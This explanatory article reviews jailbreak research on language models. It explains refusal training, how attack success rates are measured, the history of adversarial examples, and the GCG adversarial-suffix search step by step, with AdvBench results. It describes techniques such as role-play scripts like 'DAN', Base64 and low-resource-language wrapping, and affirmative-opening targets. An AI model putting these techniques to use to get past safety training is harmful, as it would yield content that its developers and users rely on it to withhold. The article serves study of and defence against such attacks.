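# Transferable adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking: how jailbreaks came to be seen as systematic weaknesses of language models

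## How a chatbot learns to refuse, and what counts as breaking it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. It may be a cleverly framed story or a string of near-gibberish. Two discoveries changed how researchers think about jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that an automatic search on small open models could produce strings that also worked on commercial chatbots. In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic showed that a long prompt full of examples of compliance can also jailbreak a model, and that adding more examples makes it more effective. Both results depend on how chatbots learn to refuse.

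### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and it picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises.

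The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit in a neural network acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes; nobody sets them by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. To do that well across chemistry forums, court judgments and detective novels, it has to learn a good deal about chemistry, law and plot, and it learns the objectionable material too.

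Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. In the typical pipeline described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the developer first fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a small set of exemplary answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Safety training is the part of this process that deals with harmful requests. It makes the opening tokens of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but", far more likely after such a request than the opening tokens of an answer.

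Safety training does not delete what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never spoils detective novels. Its pretraining text included thousands of reviews and plot summaries, so its weights encode who the murderer is in most famous ones. The developer then trains the chatbot to decline when a user asks, but the weights still encode the answer. Because the model gives every token a probability above zero, training can make a spoiler rare but not impossible.

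There is fairly good evidence that refusal training suppresses a model's dangerous knowledge without removing it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that undoing the refusal training of open models barely changed their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, but raised the share of dangerous requests they complied with from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities.

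Removing knowledge from a model seems to depend on acting early. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo "unlearning" applied after pretraining, and that leaving the unwanted text out of pretraining holds up better. They also suppressed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in, during pretraining. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much later training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. All these tests change the model's weights, which a person typing into a chat window cannot do, but a jailbreak can reach the same stored material through text.

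### The vocabulary of attack

Text alone can jailbreak a chatbot because the model receives the user's message as part of a longer document, which it then continues. The document also contains the operator's instructions and markers that show who is speaking. NIST traces many security problems to the fact that instructions and data arrive through one channel, so anything in the text can shift the probabilities of what follows. For example, a user jailbreaks a chatbot that is supposed to withhold spoilers if they ask for a school essay on the murderer's motives and the essay gives the murderer's name.

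How an attacker searches for such inputs depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only enter text and read the reply, as with a commercial chatbot. An attacker can combine the two by developing a phrase on a downloaded model (the source model) and then trying it on a commercial one (the target model). If the phrase works there, the attack has transferred. An attack is also said to transfer when it works on a request it wasn't optimised for.

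A universal attack works on many different requests. An example would be a single sentence that, when added to a question about any novel, gets a chatbot to reveal the ending. Universality is separate from transfer between models. A sentence could work for every novel on one chatbot but fail on all others, or work on ten chatbots but only for one novel. The suffixes of 2023 attracted attention because they were both universal and transferable.

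Many-shot jailbreaking, the 2024 result, relies on in-context learning and a large context window. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison" without being told to translate into French. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A small one might hold a chapter of a novel and a large one several whole books, so a larger window has room for more examples.

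### Counting successes

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate. The name misleads slightly, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the figure is usually the share of *requests* for which the attack succeeded, and a request may have had one try or hundreds. With $n$ requests and up to $K$ answers to each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests with at least one answer that passes}}{n}.$$

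The result then depends on $K$ and on what "passes" means. In the invented example below, someone asks the novel-reading chatbot to name the murderer in five books, three times each.

| Novel | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | No refusal phrase in first answer | Judge finds first answer useful | Judge finds any of three useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | names murderer | names murderer | refuses | yes | yes | yes |
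| B | rambles about crime fiction | refuses | names murderer | yes | no | yes |
| C | repeats the question | names murderer | refuses | yes | no | yes |
| D | refuses | names murderer | refuses | no | no | yes |
| E | refuses | refuses | refuses | no | no | no |
| **Rate** | | | | **60%** | **20%** | **80%** |

The same fifteen answers yield 60%, 20% or 80%, and each figure is correct under its own rule.

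Real studies show gaps at least this wide. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages that are scarce in training text, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read the 50 final answers from one target model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. But the language model was sometimes more lenient than the classifier. On an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, it counted 37.3% as successes, while the classifier counted none. The paper does not fully document which of several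 candidate answers each judge scored, so part of these gaps may come from the selection.

Checking responses for missing refusal phrases takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, which helps explain why researchers still use it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the primary measure, with a list of 30 phrases, and also reports results from a language-model judge.

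The number of tries affects a reported success rate as much as the choice of judge does. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which a suffix attack scored 31% and a rival method scored 89%. The suffix attack was scored on one answer per request, while the rival was scored on the best of 392. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

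Simply repeating a request may be enough to get past a refusal, without any attack. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to the open model Llama 2 a hundred times each, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the usefulness judge found at least one success for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on a different set of requests, with 50 plain tries each at a high temperature. That is close to the 88% that the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored in an earlier study, though the two studies used different judges. Some of those requests were hardly harmful (one asks how adult websites' subscriptions work), which presumably raises both figures. Even so, researchers should credit an attack that gets fifty tries only if it does better than fifty plain tries.

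Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The judge errs in different directions on the two, and they come out at 46% and 60%.

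Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best judge matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers but counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes, so an attack that never worked would still score about 6% with it. On a harder set with no outright refusals, only 64.7% of the answers that the weakest judge counted as successes were successes according to the human labels. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same underlying model, so these figures describe the judging methods more than the tools as released. The error rates are reason enough to distrust small differences between published success rates, and small non-zero rates in particular.

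### Negative log-likelihood and straight lines

A success rate is blunt in another way. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.01% to 1%, a test with a few dozen requests and one try at each will probably show nothing at either level. Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities can measure the change directly. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so it is usual to take the logarithm and reverse its sign:

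$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The negative log-likelihood of a response is lower when the model is more likely to produce it. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A response at 4 nats has a probability of about 1.8%, and one at 1 nat about 37%. Zou and colleagues minimized the same quantity to find text that made the opening words of a compliant answer as likely as possible.

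A power law is a relation of the form $y = Cn^{-a}$. If $n$ is the number of examples in a prompt, $y$ is the negative log-likelihood of some response, $C = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, then one example gives 4 nats, four give 2, sixteen give 1 and sixty-four give 0.5. On ordinary axes, the curve drops steeply and then flattens. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, it is a straight line, because $\log y = \log C - a\log n$. The line's height at one example is the intercept, and its steepness is the exponent.

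For a defender, changing the intercept is very different from changing the exponent. If the intercept doubles to 8 and the exponent stays the same, the response reaches 1 nat at sixty-four examples instead of sixteen, so it still gets there if the context window is long enough. Lowering the exponent flattens the line.

### Two views of the same failures

One view is that jailbreaks are separate faults, like bugs in ordinary software, which developers can patch as they turn up. The other is that they result from how developers train and scale language models, so patching individual jailbreaks doesn't remove the cause.

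Zou and colleagues leaned towards the second view when they described current methods as after-the-fact "repair" of models already capable of generating harmful content. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did too, attributing jailbreaks to a "more fundamental flaw" in how models represent their input in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Either side could cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which records that attacks have become harder but that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

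If jailbreaks are separate faults, most should affect only one model and stay fixed once patched. If they result from training and scale, attacks should carry over between models from different companies, and their strength should change in a regular way as models or prompts grow.

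## Before July 2023: what researchers expected of jailbreaks

### Hand-written jailbreaks and their patches

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The jailbreaks of that year and early 2023 were prompts that its users wrote by hand and shared on social media. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one in which the user claimed to be studying the harms of language models and asked for samples of what a model should not say. Others told the chatbot to play a character without rules, such as the widely shared "DAN". By April 2023, a website called Jailbreak Chat was ranking jailbreaks by votes.

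Developers responded by updating their models. In April 2023 Anthropic announced Claude v1.3, a version of its chatbot that it called "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described GPT-4's exposure to hostile users as "a great practice run for practical AI alignment", and was encouraged by the company's engineering process for dealing with issues. Neither company promised immunity to jailbreaks, but their approach fits the view of jailbreaks as separate bugs.

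Patching a model against one jailbreak could leave it open to others, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found in *Jailbroken*. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests and wrapped them in a popular role-play script. The script worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. That training may have gone too far, since Claude also refused a harmless request in the same script. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks they tried got Claude to comply.

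### Image classifiers that fail together

Researchers had seen a related weakness in image classifiers, the programs that label what a picture shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

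The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within their legal range. They could solve the problem only approximately, but they found a suitable change for every image they tried, on every network. The changes were usually too small to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples.

Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that had learned from different data. This was unexpected, because each change was finely tuned to one network. On handwritten digits, the share of altered images that fooled a second model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Between two neural networks that differed only in width, it was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Those two rates are modest, but larger random noise caused no errors on either network.

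Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack commercial systems. They sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple substitute model on the replies, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's 88.94%. The suffix attack of 2023 used the same approach, with an open chatbot as the substitute. Transfer rates varied much more in their laboratory tests, which compared several kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, and a neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on the kind of model the examples were made for.

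Universal attacks also had a precedent. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single, barely visible pattern to natural images could make a classifier mislabel most of them.

Researchers also had reason to expect jailbreaks to transfer poorly between models. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports a 2017 finding that adversarial examples meant to cause any error transfer easily, while those meant to produce a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on another model. A jailbreak is closer to the second case, because the attacker wants an answer to a specific request.

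### Two explanations of transfer

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) argued that attacks transfer because different models have decision boundaries that lie close together. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model switches from one label to another. They started from an image, moved in some direction and recorded where each model switched. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, so a change that goes a little past one boundary will probably cross the other as well. In one test, a change of size 1.64 was enough on average to fool the source model. The target model had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, and its boundary was about 0.63 from the source's. The attack used changes of size 5, well over the two distances combined.

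Tramèr and colleagues also asked when transfer must happen. They proved that certain conditions on the data guarantee it for some simple classes of model. The attack in the proof shifts each input along the line between the averages of the two classes, a direction that depends only on the data. They then built a modified set of digits on which adversarial examples made for a linear model failed against a quadratic one. Two models can therefore both be easy to attack without sharing adversarial examples.

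In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help to predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained a network on altered images with labels that look wrong to a person. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a classifier took it for a cat, then labelled it "cat". The network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats. If that is right, networks with different designs will learn the same brittle patterns from similar data, and the same alteration will fool them.

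This account is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in the way natural features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the account leaves out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. The distinction matters for jailbreaks because a weakness learned from shared data should transfer to other models, while a blind spot of one model should not.

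### Early results on text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended universal attacks to text. They began with a filler such as "the the the" and used gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired output more likely. They swapped those in and repeated the process over batches of examples. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that produced the 2023 suffixes, works similarly.

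Some of their triggers transferred almost perfectly. In a task where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence cut accuracy on sentences that did follow from about 90% to 0.5%, on a model not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues found that such words matched known biases in the training data, which fits the view that shared data causes transfer. Results on question answering were mixed. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on the source model and 49.7% on one of the targets, while a trigger for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 4.2% on the same target. They also found a trigger that made the 117-million-weight version of OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 produce racist text, and it worked on the 345-million-weight version too.

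In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompts found on one model would work on a much larger one. Their search method, ARCA, finds prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. They took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic comments and gave them to davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Half of the prompts produced the same first token as GPT-2, 21% produced toxic text and 4% produced the identical comment. The paper gives no comparison figure for ordinary prompts. Some of the completions were stock phrases, such as "death penalty" after "imposed the", which any good model of English would complete in the same way.

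None of this involved getting past a refusal, because GPT-2 had no safety training.

### Why chatbots with safety training looked different

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried the existing automatic attacks, ARCA and the older GBDA, on a model with safety training. They used each attack to search for up to 30 tokens that would make a model produce a toxic phrase. With these tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on the open model LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. GBDA's success rates were 16%, 10% and 1%. The low rates on Vicuna could suggest that safety training protects against automatic attacks.

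Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak. To check, they used brute force on GPT-2 to find short texts that made the model produce a very unlikely token. They then tested whether each attack could find any text with the same effect, so every test had at least one solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Since both attacks failed most of the tests even though solutions existed, failing to break Vicuna with them would not show that it is safe.

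The researchers had much more success with chatbots that accept images. Altered images made every model they tested produce the toxic text in every trial. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient step by step, whereas changing a token means jumping to a different one. The researchers conjectured that a better search could get the same results with text alone.

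Wei and colleagues pointed out another reason to distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples. Adversarial examples cause a model to make errors, while jailbreaks get it to use abilities it has, usually through text that a person can read and understand.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, the same month as the suffix paper. They argued that jailbreaks are inherent to how developers train models, and gave two reasons.

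One explanation for jailbreaks is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user can make a harmful request and ask for a reply that opens with a cheerful agreement. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, so the model follows it, and text that begins with an agreement rarely continues with a refusal.

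The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Its safety training probably included no harmful requests in Base64.

To test these ideas, the researchers built attacks based on them, then tried the attacks without the part that was supposed to matter. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable opening worked on seven of the 32 requests (22%), while asking it to begin with "Hello!" worked on two (6%). A difference of five requests is weak evidence. Forbidding the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, and reversing those rules worked on none. The most successful attack combined several techniques and worked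 on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On 317 requests the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it worked on 93% and 87%, respectively.

At least one attack succeeded on every one of the original 32 requests for both models. Each request got 28 tries, but luck probably explains little of the result, because the models ran at temperature zero and the plain requests almost never worked.

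They also found that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to decode the text. The popular role-play script, however, worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%).

The evidence for the two causes was indirect because Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques further support mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues left open whether white-box access or automatic search would produce stronger jailbreaks.

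### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had reached a similar conclusion by mathematics in April. They treat a model's probability distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt $s$ then shifts the balance between the components according to Bayes' rule:

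$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

In the chatbot that should never spoil detective novels, the spoiling component might start at odds of one to a million. If each sentence of a prompt is a hundred times more likely to come from that component, three sentences make the odds even and five raise them to 10,000 to one in favour of spoilers.

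The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The bad component has some weight, so $\alpha > 0$.
- It behaves badly after any prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average behaviour score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.
- The two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. On text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence favours $P_-$ by more than $\beta$ nats on average.

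Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

In the example, $\beta$ is about 4.6, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making spoilers a thousand times rarer would add only 1.5 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. Any training that reduces a behaviour without removing it therefore gives little protection against slightly longer prompts.

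How far the theorem applies to real chatbots depends on the second and third assumptions. A model can give every spoiler some probability without containing a component that keeps behaving badly whatever comes next. For example, a chatbot might reveal one spoiler and then apologise. The theorem also assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting its length could in theory be a safeguard.

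The theorem also doesn't give an attacker an easy way to find the prompt. The proof draws it from $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model. In a later version of the paper, Wolf and colleagues approximated $P_-$ by fine-tuning a copy of the open model Llama 2 to show an unwanted trait, then used its output as the prompt. The original chat model took on the trait after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But the traits came from a personality-style test set, so the experiment didn't test harmful requests. The theorem also covers only one model at a time and only the next sentence, so it doesn't address whether a prompt would transfer to other models or whether a long harmful answer would be useful.

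### What researchers had and had not predicted

By the time the suffix paper appeared, researchers had predicted that:

- patching one kind of jailbreak would leave others open, and more capable models would bring new ones (Wei and colleagues);
- a better automatic search might break text models with safety training (Carlini and colleagues, as a conjecture);
- a long enough prompt could bring back a behaviour that training had made rare (Wolf and colleagues, under their assumptions).

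None of these works had predicted that:

- a suffix found on small open chatbots would also work on commercial chatbots from several companies. For text generators, Wallace and colleagues and Jones and colleagues had shown transfer only from one OpenAI model to another;
- one near-gibberish string would get past refusals on many different requests;
- the effect of adding examples to a prompt would follow a power law. In the model of Wolf and colleagues, behaviour instead changes quickly once the prompt passes a certain length.

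## The 2023 method for finding suffixes automatically

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published the stronger search that Carlini and colleagues had thought possible a month earlier. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string called an adversarial suffix to the end of the user's unchanged request. The search starts from a row of placeholder tokens and changes one token at a time for several hundred steps.

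### Aiming at the opening words

A success rate is too blunt to guide the search, since almost every early candidate ends in a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore used the negative log-likelihood of a chosen reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}).$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the operator's instructions, the request and the suffix, and $x^\star$ is a target text of $H$ tokens. The search can change only the suffix, and it tries to find tokens that make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ small. The attacker also cannot change the marker that the chat program inserts between the suffix and the reply. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that this makes the task harder than in earlier work, where the attacker controlled the text up to the model's first word.

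The target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the chatbot that must not spoil detective novels, it might be "Sure, here is who the murderer is".

A complete harmful answer would be a worse target than a fixed opening. Most requests have many possible answers, and the one the researchers picked might be unlikely even from a model that complies. A suffix fitted to one answer would also be tied to one request, and the researchers wanted one that worked for many. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that computing the probability of a fixed opening takes a single pass through the network, while judging a whole answer requires generating it token by token first. They had found that a model that begins with harmful text usually continues it, as Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives would predict.

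The target can also be too short. In earlier attacks with altered images, targeting only the first token was often enough. With text, the search could make "Sure" likely by finding a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target prevents this.

However, a low loss only means that the model is likely to begin with the target opening. It may then refuse to continue, or write something useless. In one of the toxicity tests by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna produced the required abusive phrase, then wrote that it was kidding and offered its help as a polite assistant.

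### What a gradient can and cannot do with tokens

The suffixes were 20 tokens long. The original LLaMA models, on which Vicuna is based, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). That gives $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes, which is too many to try.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, trace the difficulty to text being discrete, which rules out the small gradient steps that work on images. But the network's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a researcher with white-box access can feed in embeddings that match no token, such as points between two tokens. Zou and colleagues found these attacks relatively trivial to construct. The attacks can't be used against a chatbot that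 accepts only text, and replacing each embedding with that of the nearest real token usually makes the attack fail.

GCG uses the gradient differently. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them zero except for a 1 at the token in question. The network multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, so the loss has a value even when the entries are fractions. The gradient with respect to the list therefore contains one number for every token in the vocabulary: the rate at which the loss would change if a little of that token were mixed in. For a swap of token $a$ for token $b$ at one position, the estimate is

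$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{before}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_a}.$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate in *HotFlip* to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made a classifier move a story from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Estimating the effect of every possible swap takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas computing the exact losses takes a forward pass for each swap.

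The gradient estimate is also unreliable because it assumes the loss changes linearly as one token replaces another. The gradient describes the effect of mixing in a little of the new token, but a real swap replaces the old token completely, and the loss can curve in between. The estimate is accurate enough to rule out most of the vocabulary but too rough to identify the best replacement.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *AutoPrompt* by using the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then running each one through the model to get its exact score. They were looking for words that would bring out what models had learned in pretraining, not for attacks. When they added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to sentences from film reviews, the language model RoBERTa filled in the next blank with a word of the right sentiment 91% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

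### One step of the search

Each step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss of the current suffix and its gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the combined shortlist and compute the exact loss of each.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss as the starting point for the next step.

With 20 positions and about 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps. The shortlist keeps 256 per position, or 5,120 in all, and the model scores 512 of those, or 0.08% of all possible swaps. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher.

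The invented example below shows a single step with a vocabulary of five words: rain, king, moon, spoon and seven. Someone asks a chatbot about the weather, and the target is a reply that begins "Once upon a time". The two-word suffix starts as "rain rain", which gives a loss of 6.0 nats, meaning the model assigns the target opening a probability of about 0.25%. Eight single-word swaps are possible. The method uses the gradient to shortlist two per position, then scores three of these four with the model.

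| New suffix | Estimated loss | On the shortlist | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| king rain | 4.1 | yes | 4.4 |
| moon rain | 4.8 | yes | not drawn |
| spoon rain | 5.9 | no | – |
| seven rain | 6.3 | no | – |
| rain moon | 3.5 | yes | 5.7 |
| rain king | 5.2 | yes | **3.9** |
| rain spoon | 5.6 | no | – |
| rain seven | 6.1 | no | – |

The search chooses "rain king", which has the best exact score and raises the probability of the target to 2%. Using the estimates alone, it would have chosen "rain moon", which barely helps. The next step computes a new gradient, since the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. "Moon" might now be the best word for the first position, and "moon king" might lower the loss to 2.1 nats, a probability of 12%.

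A full search repeats the step 500 times. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that a search on two source models takes 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 512 exact scores and one gradient computation per step on each model. They also estimate that GCG requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

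Vocabularies have grown since then. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, which would mean about 2.6 million and 5.2 million possible swaps per step. The compute needed for a step depends mainly on how many swaps the method scores exactly, so it need not grow in proportion to the vocabulary, but the same 512 would be a much smaller share of the possible swaps.

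The loop isn't specific to harmful requests. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), for example, tests GCG on working out which input made a model give a certain output.

### One suffix for many requests

The steps above produce a suffix for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues took 25 harmful requests, gave each its own affirmative opening as a target, and ran the same loop on the sum of the losses. They used the combined gradient to shortlist tokens and kept the swap with the lowest total loss. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all 25 at once.

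The sum can also include several source models. The gradient has one entry per token, so the method can add up the gradients of models that share a vocabulary, as the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna do. Embeddings from different models can't be added this way because they differ in length and in what their numbers represent. The researchers used both Vicuna models to make the suffixes they later tried on commercial chatbots, and in one run they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot.

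Adding up the losses probably also filters out flukes, because a swap that exploits a peculiarity of one request is unlikely to be chosen if it makes the other 24 targets less likely.

### AdvBench and the results on the source models

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the method. Half of it consists of 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, averaging 16 tokens. The optimised tokens are the entire user message, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, with the optimised tokens added as a suffix. Here the attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, though deciding this sometimes took human judgement.

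The researchers compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two other methods, GBDA and PEZ, on Vicuna-7B and on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four methods optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. For the first two columns of results below, they ran a separate search for each of 100 strings or behaviours. For the last two columns, they searched for one suffix on 25 behaviours and then tried it on 100 new ones.

| Source model | Method | Exact string | One suffix per behaviour | One suffix: the 25 it was optimised on | One suffix: 100 new behaviours |
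|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

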